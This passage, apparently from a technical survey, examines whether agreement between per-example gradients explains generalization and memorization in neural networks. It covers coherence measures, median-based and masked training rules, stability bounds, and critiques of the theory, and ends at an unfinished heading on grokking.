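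Measuring coherence layer by layer does not fully solve the problem. When Chatterjee and Zielinski trained the two-unit network on L, where only one hidden unit receives the common feature, both output weights had an alpha of 1, so a layer's coherence can't show whether the features it receives will generalize.

The explanation is convincing for AlexNet, but it came after the measurement and weakens the original prediction. If one incoherent layer is enough to explain memorization, a high overall figure can no longer refute the hypothesis, and researchers must choose beforehand which layer matters. The first layer is the obvious choice for random pixels, but the choice is less clear for real pictures with random labels, since edges and textures may still be useful in that layer. Chatterjee and Zielinski call finding a measure that accounts for the network's structure an important open problem.

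### Coherence with random labels

An earlier paper, *Making Coherence Out of Nothing At All* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2020), measured m-coherence in ResNet and Inception networks on ImageNet and on versions of it with label noise. With random labels, m-coherence reached the hundreds, although it should stay close to 1 if a network fits each image independently. The paper concludes that networks find common patterns even when generalization is impossible, and that this exposes a gap in the theory.

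Some of this coherence may be an artifact. The 2020 paper handled batch normalization with stored running averages, which can greatly inflate coherence. When Chatterjee and Zielinski later used the mini-batch method instead, a ResNet-50 still had much higher m-coherence on true labels than on random ones. The gap remained when they scaled every mini-batch gradient to length 1, so longer gradients don't explain it.

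The artifact cannot explain AlexNet's coherence of 40 on noise images, because that network had no batch normalization. Chatterjee and Mishchenko had earlier found that a network trained on shuffled labels had few signals specific to one digit, which also suggests that memorization uses components shared across examples. Coherence well above 1 is therefore compatible with pure memorization, even if the values in the hundreds were too high.

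### Comparing gradients with the weights

A newer measure compares each example's gradient with the network's current weights instead of with other gradients. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025), in *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, define the alignment of example $i$ as

$$\gamma_i = \cos(-g_i,\, w)$$

where $w$ is the vector of weights. If $\gamma_i$ is positive, a step for that example pushes the weights further in the direction they already point. The idea comes from a theorem that, for data a network can classify perfectly, long training brings the gradients into line with the weights.

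Gradient-weight alignment, or GWA, summarizes these values for a whole dataset:

$$\text{GWA} = \frac{\text{mean of } \gamma_i}{\text{excess kurtosis of } \gamma_i + 1.2}$$

Excess kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution and high when a few examples have extreme values. Dividing by it lowers GWA when the mean depends heavily on unusual examples.

GWA is related to the measures based on pairs. If every gradient is scaled to length 1, the average gradient is at least as long as its component along $w$, whose length is the absolute value of the mean $\gamma$. Alpha for the scaled gradients is therefore at least the square of the mean $\gamma$. For example, a mean of 0.3 implies an alpha of at least 0.09. When the mean is near zero, alpha can be low or high, because gradients can share a direction that is perpendicular to the weights.

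Hölzl and colleagues compute GWA only for the last layer, which takes almost no extra time, and found that including the other layers made the signal worse. They used GWA to decide when to stop training without a validation set (data set aside for checking progress). They picked the point with the highest GWA after a warm-up period and compared the network's test accuracy with that of networks chosen by validation accuracy. The table gives averages over three runs, in percent, for a vision transformer (ViT) and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network.

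| Network and dataset | Validation set of 10% | Validation set of 1% | GWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 81.10 | 79.99 | 81.57 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 with 17% wrong labels | 75.23 | 74.75 | 75.70 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 73.01 | 73.46 | 73.28 |
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 89.86 | 90.62 | 89.73 |
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10 with 17% wrong labels | 82.30 | 83.01 | 82.55 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 71.24 | 71.60 | 71.25 |

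GWA does about as well as a validation set, which makes it useful in practice. Its gains over the 10 percent validation set are mostly smaller than the spread between runs, and some may come from the extra training data, since GWA needs no images set aside.

Noisy labels provide more direct evidence about memorization. While a network was overfitting on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, GWA had a rank correlation of 0.97 with validation accuracy but only 0.56 with training accuracy. Gradient length instead had a correlation of 0.24 with validation accuracy and 0.90 with training accuracy. Nearly all the images with negative $\gamma$ in the noisy dataset had wrong labels. This fits the earlier example of one wrong label in L, where the first step raised the loss on the mislabeled example.

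But GWA also rises under pure memorization. When Hölzl and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels, the mean alignment began near zero, rose sharply as the network started to memorize, and stayed high. GWA rose with it before declining. They see this rise and decline as a recognizable sign of memorization, though recognizing it requires the whole curve. The two-unit network suggests that the last layer behaves this way because, once the layers below have memorized the examples, all the examples can push the output weights in the same direction.

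### Memorized text

In language models, memorization often means reproducing training text word for word. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Pythia, a family of models with public training data and many saved checkpoints. The paper counted a sequence as memorized if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly.

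They compared 32 memorized sequences that occur more than five times in the training data ("recited") with 32 that occur at most five times ("recollected"). Two control groups contained sequences that occur equally often but that the model had not memorized. At each checkpoint, they inserted the sequences into a batch of ordinary training text and calculated the step Adam would take. They had to leave out momentum and estimate Adam's record of past gradient sizes, because the developers had not released it.

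Eichin and colleagues measured "self-alignment", the cosine between a sequence's own contribution to the step and the direction that would lower its loss. In the billion-weight model, self-alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences through most of training, around 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for controls.

These figures measure how closely each sequence's contribution to the weight update points against its own gradient, not how well examples agree with each other. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, self-alignment would be 1 for every sequence. Much of the shortfall from 1 can come from Adam's rescaling. For example, if a gradient is (1, 0.1) and the two weights have typical gradient sizes of 1 and 0.01, Adam turns it into a step proportional to (1, 10), and the cosine between the two vectors is about 0.2. Higher self-alignment means that Adam distorts a sequence's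 gradient less, so more of each exposure goes towards fitting that sequence.

The comparison with other training data bears more directly on coherence. From step 256 onwards, the rest of the batch pushed against the recited sequences, and this opposition grew until the end of training. Other text was steadily overwriting them, mostly in the lower layers, which would explain why the model needed to see them so often. Recollected sequences had near-zero alignment with other data, so other text overwrote them little. This is the difference between cancellation and dilution again, because a model can keep a perpendicular direction after few exposures but has to keep renewing an opposed one. However, the controls also had near-zero alignment with other data, so this measure doesn't separate recollected text from text the model never memorized.

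Repetition also complicates the link between strong directions and generalization. A sequence that occurs 100 times acts as 100 examples with the same gradient at any given set of weights. These gradients add up to a strong direction, even though it may not help with any other text. Recited sequences began to diverge from the controls after 256 steps and recollected ones after about 1,000, while performance on a test of basic grammar levelled off around step 10,000. So these models began memorizing while they were still learning general patterns, whereas the MNIST networks learned general patterns first and memorized the wrong labels afterwards.

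Even among memorized sequences, the gradients of different recited sequences aligned throughout training. Until about step 20,000, most of this alignment came from attention layers low in the network. When Eichin and colleagues set the weights of one attention head in the first layer to zero, the billion-weight model could reproduce only 5 recited sequences and 1 recollected one, and its loss on control text rose by about 0.25. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion weights or more. At least in the smaller models, part of the alignment seems to reflect a general ability to recite.

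Eichin and colleagues tried to predict from a single checkpoint which of the 128 sequences the finished model would memorize. At step 10,000, a simple linear classifier was right 84.4 percent of the time when given only the sequence's loss. It was right 75.0 percent of the time when given instead three alignment measures, the size of the updates, and the loss's sensitivity to those updates. With all of these inputs, it was right 90.6 percent of the time. For the model with 6.9 billion weights, adding the other measures to the loss raised accuracy from 77.3 to 88.3 percent.

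## What happens when the weak directions are suppressed?

Coherence and generalization often occur together, but something else could cause both. For example, clean labels might align the gradients and separately give the network a pattern that carries over to new data. An intervention can distinguish these possibilities. If weak directions cause memorization, removing them from every update should prevent it, even with the same data, architecture and learning rate.

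Chatterjee took the idea for such a test from random forests, which stop overfitting if each leaf must hold a minimum number of examples. The counterpart in gradient descent is a rule that moves a weight only when several examples push it in the same direction.

### Clipping each weight's gradients

Winsorized gradient descent limits the influence of extreme values, one weight at a time:

1. For weight $j$, collect the gradients $g_{ij}$ of all $m$ examples $i$.
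2. Find the value $l_j$ at the $c$-th percentile and the value $u_j$ at the $(100-c)$-th.
3. Raise every gradient below $l_j$ to $l_j$, and lower every gradient above $u_j$ to $u_j$.
4. Average the results and update the weight as usual.

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - \eta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min\big(\max(g_{ij},\,l_j),\,u_j\big)$$

With $c = 0$ this is ordinary gradient descent, and with $c = 50$ it uses the median.

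On dataset L, the four gradients for an idiosyncratic weight are $-r$, 0, 0 and 0, so their median is 0. All four gradients for the common weight are $-r$, so their median is $-r$. The median gradient is therefore

$$\tilde g = -r\,(0,0,0,0,0,1)$$

The median removes every idiosyncratic direction, so only the common weight grows, and it reaches 1. The model then predicts the full target for the held-out example, compared with 0.8 of it under averaging. On M, the median is zero for every weight. The model therefore learns nothing, which makes its generalization gap zero.

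Chatterjee tested the method on the same five versions of MNIST as before, from clean to fully shuffled labels. The network had three hidden layers of 256 units. To save computation, Chatterjee clipped within batches of 100 examples, so $c = 2$ clips the two highest and two lowest gradient values for each weight.

Shuffling training labels distorts the gap between training and test accuracy, which is used to measure overfitting. With half the training labels shuffled, a network that reads every digit correctly matches only 55 percent of them, but it matches all of the unshuffled test labels. Chatterjee therefore compared training accuracy with the accuracy expected on the test digits if the same share of their labels were shuffled.

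By this measure, overfitting grew more slowly as $c$ increased. With $c$ at 2 or more, training accuracy never exceeded the share of correct labels, and with strong clipping it could fall well below that share. Chatterjee and Zielinski add that clipping slowed the fitting of purely random labels much more than that of true labels.

Networks trained on MNIST with clean labels have almost no generalization gap to reduce. In *Weak and Strong Gradient Directions*, Zielinski, Krishnan and Chatterjee (2020) repeated the test on CIFAR-10, where the gap is larger, using a 32-layer ResNet and batches of 32. Clipping two or four values at each end reduced the gap on true labels. With completely random labels, clipping two values at each end stopped the network from learning the training set at all.

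### The median of three micro-batches

Winsorizing needs a separate gradient for each example. These gradients take a lot of computation for large networks and are undefined with batch normalization. Zielinski and colleagues instead split each batch into three micro-batches, average the gradients within each, and take the median of the three averages for each weight, a method they call M3. RM3, a variant that needs less computation, takes the median of the current mini-batch gradient and the previous two.

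For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with 0, 50 or 100 percent random labels, RM3 produced a smaller generalization gap than ordinary stochastic gradient descent at every noise level. M3 produced an even smaller gap. With 50 percent noise, RM3 fitted the pristine examples well but not the corrupt ones, while stochastic gradient descent fitted both. Averaging the same three gradients instead of taking their median gave almost the same results as ordinary training, so reusing old gradients can't explain the effect.

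Chatterjee and Zielinski later trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with none, half or all of the training images replaced by noise. They compared two training rules that both used three micro-batches of 256 images and differed only in whether they averaged the gradients or took the median.

| Training images | Gap with averaging (points) | Gap with M3 (points) | What M3 learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All real | 47.15 | 43.34 | Almost all images |
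| Half real, half noise | 77.13 | 25.90 | The real images, not the noise |

When all the images were noise, averaging memorized them and M3 learned nothing.

Zielinski and colleagues explain M3 with an idealized case like L, in which each example's idiosyncratic component has its own weights. At most one of the three micro-batches pushes any such weight, so the median push on it is zero. In a real network, many examples push the same weight. If one example's push is small compared with the differences between micro-batches, its micro-batch is still the median about a third of the time, and the median then includes the whole push. Averaging always includes a third of the push, so the expected effect is the same.

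M3 can therefore suppress only pushes that stand out from the rest of the variation in a weight's gradient. Hidden units that respond to very few images might produce such pushes. M3 works on real networks in the experiments, but the idealized case doesn't fully explain why.

### How much of the smaller gap comes from fitting less?

A gap can shrink because test accuracy rises or because training accuracy falls. In the run with 50 percent noise, averaging reached 100 percent training accuracy, so its gap of 77.13 points implies a test accuracy of about 22.9 percent. M3's training accuracy stayed below 50 percent, so its test accuracy was at most 24.1 percent.

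Nearly all of the 51-point reduction therefore came from not fitting the noise images. If M3 fitted all the real images, its gap on those images alone was about 76 points, compared with 77 for averaging. This is good evidence that suppressing weak directions keeps the network from memorizing noise, but suppressing them gave it little or no advantage on new images.

The run on real images is more encouraging. Averaging ended with a test accuracy of about 52.9 percent. M3 did better if its training accuracy ended above 96.2 percent, and Chatterjee and Zielinski report that it almost reached 100, so M3's test accuracy could be as much as 3.8 points higher. This run also comes closest to comparing the methods at equal training loss, although networks with similar training accuracy can still have different losses.

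RM3 fitted real data less completely than ordinary training did. Judging from the accuracies that Zielinski and colleagues report for groups of images, RM3 learned about 84 percent of the ImageNet training set, while ordinary training learned all of it. This lower training accuracy must account for some of the reduction in the gap between training and test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, light winsorizing left test accuracy about the same, so the gap shrank mainly because training accuracy fell.

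Early stopping is the obvious alternative to suppressing weak directions. With noisy labels, the test accuracy of ordinary training on ImageNet rose to a peak and then fell as the network memorized the wrong labels. Zielinski and colleagues suggest that some wrong labels agree by accident, and that the network applies the resulting false patterns to new images. Stopping at the peak avoids much of this damage without changing how gradients are averaged. To show an advantage over early stopping, M3 should therefore beat the peak accuracy of ordinary training, not just its final accuracy.

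A median step can also be shorter than an average one. Ordinary training fits noise images later than real ones, so a run slowed by shorter steps might end before the network fits the noise images. A useful control would shorten the average steps to the length of the median ones. But slower training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since M3 fit real images only slightly more slowly than averaging did.

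### Rare patterns look like noise

Zielinski and colleagues also examined which real images RM3 failed to learn. They rated each image's difficulty by how many of eight partly trained networks had not yet learned it.

| Networks that had not learned the image | Number of images | Accuracy with RM3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 328,400 | 99.15 |
| 4 | 60,389 | 94.46 |
| 7 | 99,056 | 86.61 |
| 8 | 422,014 | 61.01 |

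RM3 failed on about 202,000 images, and more than 80 percent of them belonged to the hardest group. Zielinski and colleagues had predicted this, because hard examples should depend more on weak directions. But these images had their original labels, most of which are presumably correct, so suppressing weak directions removed real information along with the noise.

A model can fail to learn a small category in the same way. Suppose 5 examples in a batch of 100 share a feature that the other 95 lack, and the feature has its own weight. The gradients for that weight are −1 for the 5 examples and 0 for the others, so the median is 0 and the model never learns the feature. With averaging, the model would learn it at a twentieth of the speed of a feature that all 100 examples share.

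With winsorizing, the result depends sharply on $c$. At $c = 4$, the rule raises the four lowest values to the fifth lowest, which is also −1, so the gradient doesn't change. At $c = 5$, it raises all five values to 0. The rule then treats the five examples like unrelated outliers, even though they agree perfectly and the feature would help with every new member of the category.

Suppression can remove even a direction shared by a whole class. A random batch of 100 MNIST digits contains on average about ten of each digit, but about 32 percent of batches contain eight or fewer of a given digit. In those batches, $c = 8$ completely removes a direction that helps only with that digit.

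M3 keeps a pattern's gradient only when at least two of the three micro-batches contain the pattern. The table shows the expected M3 step relative to the average step, for micro-batches of 256 ImageNet images. The values hold if the pattern has its own weight and each image with the pattern pushes that weight equally.

| Images with the pattern | Share of the training set | M3 step relative to averaging |
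|---|---|---|
| 12,800 | 1% | 96% |
| 1,280 (about one ImageNet class) | 0.1% | 52% |
| 128 | 0.01% | 7% |
| 1 | less than 0.0001% | 0% |

A network could still learn the pattern with 128 images, but it would need far more steps.

Correct exceptions pose a similar problem. In the version of L where example 4 has the target −1, that target could be a mistake, or it could be correct, like the label "mammal" on a whale among fish. Under the median, the common weight rises to 1, and the model predicts the held-out example perfectly, whereas under averaging it predicts only 0.4 of the target. But the median also makes the model get example 4 completely wrong, which is desirable only if the target is a mistake. The gradients are the same either way, so no rule based on gradients alone can distinguish a mistake from a correct exception.

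Research on memorization suggests such cases are common. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues note that networks often memorize underrepresented, hard examples. *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation* (2021) concludes that difficult examples in real data contain more information than easy ones, and that memorizing them may improve generalization.

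Robust averages are also used when the goal is to ignore a minority of gradients. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026) covers training spread over many computers, some of which may be faulty or hostile. It defines two robust ways to combine their gradients: the median for each weight, and the trimmed mean, which drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values before averaging. These rules can protect training from false gradients, but an honest computer with unusual data may look like a faulty one.

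### Instability and cost

Median steps can also increase the training loss. In the example with one target of −1, the average loss starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.375 when the common weight reaches 0.5. Median steps continue to raise the weight after that, because doing so reduces the loss on three of the four examples, and the average loss is back at 0.5 when the weight reaches 1.

On MNIST, strong winsorizing made both training and test accuracy peak and then fall. Chatterjee attributed this partly to steps that no longer follow the slope of the average loss. Chatterjee and Zielinski later suggested that suppression might strengthen the feedback between layers along strong directions, but had not established the cause. M3 was also sensitive to the learning rate. With half the images replaced by noise, training was stable at 0.2 but unstable at 0.1. Zielinski and colleagues found more instability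 when the labels were clean, and turned off momentum because it caused similar problems.

Large micro-batches average away most of the differences that the median is supposed to filter, so M3 behaves more like ordinary training. Smaller ones avoid this but make the statistics for batch normalization unreliable and suppress more of the gradient.

M3 took about 30 percent longer than ordinary training in the ImageNet experiments, while RM3 added less than 1 percent. Winsorizing was much more demanding because it stored every example's gradient. *Per-example gradients* (Roulet and Agarwala, 2025) shows that software can compute some statistics of per-example gradients with almost no extra time or memory. The percentiles used in winsorizing may not be among them, since they require comparing all the examples' values for each weight.

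### Agreement across environments

Averaging can also favor patterns that many examples share but that fail on new kinds of data. *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two second-hand books of chess puzzles. One has arrows that give away the solutions, and the other has handwritten answers. A student could solve every puzzle by learning to read both kinds of hint, without learning chess. Within each book, all the puzzles support the same shortcut, so the student would have to compare the books to see that each shortcut works in only one of them.

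Their method, the AND-mask, compares gradients from different environments, such as the two books. For each weight $j$, it counts the signs of the gradients $g_{ej}$ from $d$ environments and keeps the average gradient only if

$$\Big|\sum_{e=1}^{d}\operatorname{sign}(g_{ej})\Big| \ge \tau d$$

The mask sets a weight's gradient to zero unless enough environments agree on its sign. With ten environments and a threshold $\tau$ of 0.6, at least eight must agree if none of the gradients is zero. Unlike the median, the mask doesn't change the size of the average gradients it keeps.

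Parascandolo and colleagues tested the AND-mask on artificial data with two ways to classify each example. A complicated spiral pattern was the same in every environment, while a simple shortcut differed between environments. The shortcuts were easy to learn even from the pooled data, but they were random in the test data. Only the AND-mask reached perfect test accuracy, while standard regularization and two methods designed for multiple environments failed.

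They also applied the mask to CIFAR-10, treating each image as its own environment. Even a slight increase in the threshold quickly prevented memorization of random labels, while a network trained on the original labels still generalized. With 25 percent of the labels shuffled, the baseline's test accuracy peaked early and then fell as it memorized the wrong labels, while test accuracy with the mask rose slowly but steadily. This result concerns test accuracy directly, so it is a better response than a smaller gap between training and test accuracy to the objection that the network is just fitting the training data less.

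In another test, networks learned to imitate a skilled player of the video game CoinRun from 64 levels. After 1,024 trials of different settings for each method, the ten best runs with the mask had a lower loss on new levels than the ten best without it. Parascandolo and colleagues still doubt that the mask would be practical for every application. Like the median, the mask also has difficulty with rare categories, because a pattern that occurs in only a few environments can't reach a high threshold.

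### Skipping updates without agreement

A more recent method, from *Beyond Gradient Averaging in Parallel Optimization* (Chaubard, Eddy and Kochenderfer, 2024), filters whole gradients instead of single weights. It starts with the gradient of one randomly chosen micro-batch and adds the gradients of others only if their cosine similarity with the running sum is high enough. If it adds none, it skips the update.

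The idea for the filter came from an experiment that trained a ResNet-18 on pure noise. The network reached 100 percent training accuracy, but after the first few steps the cosine similarity between micro-batch gradients never rose above 0.01. On CIFAR-100 and a version with noisy labels, the filter improved validation accuracy by 0.2 to 18.2 percent over ordinary averaging. The improvement shrank as the micro-batches grew.

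These gains are on unseen images, so fitting the training data less closely can't explain them. But the filter doesn't remove weak directions from the updates it accepts. The main experiments used two micro-batches, so each step either applied the ordinary average of their gradients or was skipped. Gradients tend to become perpendicular late in training, so the filter may work partly like early stopping. Chaubard and colleagues also searched for the best threshold in each experiment, which gave their method an extra setting to tune. Every micro-batch of 100 images contained exactly one image per class, so no class was rare enough to test whether the filter harms small categories.

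## Does alignment explain why networks generalize?

Median and masked updates reduce memorization, so agreement between gradients evidently affects what a network learns. To explain generalization, an argument must also connect agreement at single steps to the finished model's performance on unseen data. Chatterjee and Zielinski argue that coherence makes training stable and that stable training produces models that generalize.

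### From stability to generalization

Algorithmic stability means that replacing one training example with another from the same source changes the trained model only a little. Let $S$ be a training set of $m$ examples and $A(S)$ the model trained on it. Let $S^{(i)}$ be the same set with example $z_i$ replaced by a fresh one, and $\ell(A, z)$ the loss of model $A$ on example $z$. The expected stability is

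$$\text{stab} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \Big(\ell(A(S^{(i)}), z_i) - \ell(A(S), z_i)\Big)\right]$$

This is how much an example's loss rises, on average, when another example replaces it in the training set. A small value means training is stable.

The expected stability equals the expected generalization gap. The set $S^{(i)}$ does not contain $z_i$, so $z_i$ is a test example for the model trained on $S^{(i)}$, and the first term averages to the test loss. The second term averages to the training loss.

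Datasets L and M illustrate the identity. If example 5 replaces example 4 in L, the retrained model predicts 0.8 of the target for example 4, and the loss on that example rises from 0 to ½ × 0.2² = 0.02. After the same replacement in M, the prediction is 0 and the loss rises to 0.5. The original models, trained without example 5, have these same losses on it.

Stability in this sense is the same thing as generalization, so the link between them needs no evidence but also explains nothing. The explanation of why networks generalize therefore depends entirely on the claim that coherence makes training stable.

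Chatterjee and Zielinski argue for that claim informally, by induction over training steps. The initial weights don't depend on the training data. When many examples support a direction, the weights would still move along it if any one of those examples were removed, so the step preserves stability. Movement along a direction that only one example supports would disappear without that example, so steps along weak directions make the model depend more and more on individual examples.

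### The generalization theorem

The formal version, from 2022, bounds the gap after $T$ steps of gradient descent, with or without random batches:

$$|\text{gap}| \le \frac{L^2}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T}(1+\eta_k\beta)\right]\eta_t\,\sqrt{2\,(1-\alpha(w_{t-1}))}$$

- $m$ is the number of training examples, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$.
- $L$ is an upper limit on the length of any example's gradient.
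- $\beta$ limits how fast a gradient can change as the weights move.
- $\alpha(w_{t-1})$ is the coherence of the whole data distribution at the weights just before step $t$.

The proof follows two training runs that differ in one example:

1. Both runs start from the same weights and use the same batches, except that one has $z_i$ where the other has its replacement $z_i'$.
2. Each step stretches the existing distance between the two sets of weights by a factor of at most $1+\eta_t\beta$. If the batch of $b$ examples includes the replaced one, the step also adds at most $\eta_t/b$ times the distance between the gradients of $z_i$ and $z_i'$.
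3. A random batch includes that example with probability $b/m$. The average addition is therefore $\eta_t/m$ times the distance between the gradients, whatever the batch size.
4. For two random gradients $g$ and $g'$, the average of $|g-g'|^2$ is $2(1-\alpha)$ times the average squared length. The average distance is therefore at most $L\sqrt{2(1-\alpha)}$.
5. Adding up these contributions, each stretched by all later steps, limits the final distance between the weights. Multiplying by $L$ turns this into a limit on the difference in loss.

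Differences that arise early have more time to grow, so coherence early in training counts for more than coherence later on.

Step 4 is fully justified only at the start of training. It treats $z_i$ and $z_i'$ as fresh examples, but after the first update the weights may depend on $z_i$. Suppose each example's own feature in a dataset like L has size ½ instead of 1. Alpha for fresh examples is then 0.8, and step 4 bounds the average distance between the two gradients at 0.63 of a typical gradient's length. But once the model has fitted $z_i$, the gradient of $z_i$ is zero, so its distance from a fresh example's gradient is that gradient's full length.

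This proof doesn't establish the theorem, though the theorem may still be true because the rest of the bound is so loose. Chatterjee and Zielinski write that their theorem, unlike Liu and colleagues' one-step ratio, doesn't need training and test gradients to follow the same distribution, but step 4 relies on something very close to that assumption.

### A bound that barely distinguishes real data from noise

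The theorem extends a 2016 bound for stochastic gradient descent by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, which depends on the length of training but not on the dataset. Such a bound can't explain why the same setup generalizes on real data but not on random data. The coherence factor, which does depend on the dataset, was meant to explain this difference.

In practice, alignment barely changes the factor $\sqrt{2(1-\alpha)}$. With a sample of 50,000, an m-coherence of 40 (the ResNet-50's peak on real images) means an $\alpha$ of 0.0008 and a factor of 1.4136. An m-coherence of 1 means an $\alpha$ of 0.00002 and a factor of 1.4142, a difference of 0.04 percent. Halving the factor would take an $\alpha$ of 0.75.

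The other terms can even rank datasets in the wrong order. The table applies the theorem to datasets L and M after 35 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The values of $L$ and $\beta$ are taken from the runs, and $\alpha$ from an unlimited supply of similar examples.

| | L | M |
|---|---|---|
| $L^2$ | 2 | 1 |
| $\beta$ | 2 | 1 |
| Coherence factor | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Bound on the gap | 147 | 9.6 |
| Actual gap in loss | 0.02 | 0.41 |

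M has the larger gap but the smaller bound. Inputs in L have one more nonzero feature, which makes their gradients longer and makes them change faster, and these effects outweigh the advantage from coherence.

Chatterjee and Zielinski call their bound "extremely loose" and consider it useful only qualitatively. They suspect a tighter one would have to use the coherence of individual layers, or of the least coherent cut through the network. Loose bounds are common in this field. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) notes that classical bounds are typically vacuous for modern networks, meaning they allow any generalization gap.

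### Sharper results about gradients

A more exact link between agreement and generalization exists for a single step. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, treat each example in a batch of $b$ as a test example for a step based on the others. To first order, the average drop in its loss is

$$\eta\cdot\frac{1}{b(b-1)}\sum_{a\neq c} g_a\cdot g_c$$

This is the learning rate times the average dot product between different examples. At the first step it is η on L and zero on M. The formula predicts performance on new data only if the network hasn't already trained on the batch. Litman and Guo acknowledge that this condition fails when the same examples are reused in later epochs.

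They turned the formula into a training rule that updates a weight only if

$$\mu^2 > \frac{\sigma^2}{b-1}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of that weight's gradient over the batch and $\sigma^2$ its variance. For an idiosyncratic weight in L both sides equal 1/16, so the rule leaves the weight alone. The common weight has no variance, so it moves. On this dataset the rule therefore does the same as taking the median.

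Litman and Guo added a version of this rule to Adam and used it to fine-tune a language model with half a billion weights on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They had swapped the two answers in 30 percent of the pairs. On clean evaluation data, the model's accuracy at telling the preferred answer from the rejected one rose from 0.566 to 0.641, so the improvement can't come merely from fitting the training data less.

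Other work uses the spread of gradients to bound generalization error for whole training runs. *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD* (2021) uses the average squared distance between a batch's gradient and the gradient for the whole data distribution. *Learning Trajectories are Generalization Indicators* (2023) uses the covariance and length of gradients along the path of training. For individual gradients of a given length, the spread is proportional to $1-\alpha$, so less coherence means more spread.

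Banerjee, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Loss Gradient Gaussian Width based Generalization and Optimization Guarantees*, use the Gaussian width of the set of gradients that the loss can produce. This width measures how far the set extends, on average, in a random direction. If it is small, the average training gradient stays close to the average for the whole distribution, even when the training data is reused. This addresses the difficulty in step 4 for averages, but not for single examples. Banerjee and colleagues describe tight bounds for deep networks as a promise of this approach and don't claim to have them yet.

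### Objections to the explanation

Explaining generalization by alignment risks being circular, partly because similarity depends on the gradients. Also, by Litman and Guo's formula, agreement between fresh examples' gradients is the same thing as generalization at a single step, so saying that the network generalizes because those gradients agree would restate the fact to be explained.

Chatterjee and Zielinski's claim avoids this problem because researchers can measure agreement using only the training data, and can change how training responds to it, as M3 does. Interventions like M3 support the hypothesis far better than the theorem does. But agreement among training examples doesn't guarantee agreement with unseen ones. AlexNet, for example, had high coherence on noise images.

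Carbonnelle (2022), in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, objects that the intuition "only holds at the very beginning of training", when the network still misclassifies most examples. Carbonnelle built an artificial dataset with two classes of 15 clusters each and added enough noise that some examples resembled the opposite class more than their own. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units soon learned the ordinary examples, while its loss on these difficult examples rose. By about the sixth step, the difficult examples accounted for as much of the total loss as all the others.

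Chatterjee and Zielinski accept that a few examples come to dominate the average gradient. In their account, this reduces stability and leads to overfitting, which is why stopping early helps. Carbonnelle's results fit this account less well, because the examples that dominated later in training seem to have been useful. The network reached 96.1 percent accuracy on unseen examples, but only 80 to 84 percent when Carbonnelle trained it on data with less noise and so fewer difficult examples.

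Coherence isn't necessary for generalization either, as Chatterjee and Zielinski acknowledge. A model can have a small generalization gap because training was short, or because it has many examples and few weights. They fitted a straight line, which has only two weights, to 100 noisy points. With little noise, each point helped 40 others. With a hundred times as much noise, each helped at most 5, although a line can do little to memorize 100 points. The hypothesis is therefore about networks with more weights than examples.

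The hardest objection to answer is that the theory doesn't predict from a dataset and an architecture whether gradients will align, so researchers have to train the network and measure. For example, Chatterjee and Zielinski offer only a conjecture about why wider networks often generalize better. They suggest that a wide network contains more subnetworks, so its most coherent one is likely to be more coherent than a narrow network's.

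Alignment can also depend on the data in unexpected ways. In modular addition, a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If the fixed number is 97, the answer to 60 + 50 is 13. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) reports that the loss on this task at first falls faster with random labels than with correct ones, which is the opposite of what a simple coherence account would predict.

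A likely reason is that with correct labels, every answer occurs equally often with each first number, so knowing one number doesn't help predict the answer. With random labels, some answers occur more often with a given number by chance, and examples that share that number can then push the weights the same way. This agreement doesn't help the network predict new examples. The same paper tries to use the distribution of the training data to derive which patterns a small network will learn, which is the kind of account the coherence theory lacks.

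### Does generalization need random batches?

The theory predicts that full-batch gradient descent also generalizes, because the batch size drops out at step 3 of the proof. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021). In the table, each full-batch run keeps the changes from the row above.

| Training method | Steps | Validation accuracy (%) |
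|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42 |
| Longer training, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| Limit on the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| Gradient penalty, doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68 |

Even 75.42 percent is far above the 10 percent expected from guessing. The unmodified full-batch network also trained poorly, so its low accuracy is partly due to a failure to fit the data and is weaker evidence about the gap.

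These runs still included random cropping and flipping. Geiping and colleagues then replaced this with ten fixed variants of each image, so that nothing in full-batch training was random. Full-batch training reached 95.11 percent and stochastic gradient descent 95.20 percent. Without the variants, full-batch training reached 89.17 percent and stochastic gradient descent, with newly tuned settings, 90.07 percent.

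The gradient penalty, which is related to coherence, splits the data into fixed blocks and penalizes the average squared length of their gradients. That average equals the squared length of the overall gradient plus the average squared distance of the blocks' gradients from it, so the penalty also discourages disagreement between blocks.

The experiment confirms that random batches aren't essential. It is weaker support for Chatterjee and Zielinski's original prediction, which concerned very small learning rates and used ImageNet as the example. Geiping and colleagues used learning rates of up to 0.8, and their best results needed the extra penalty.

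### Grokking and the gap that should never shrink

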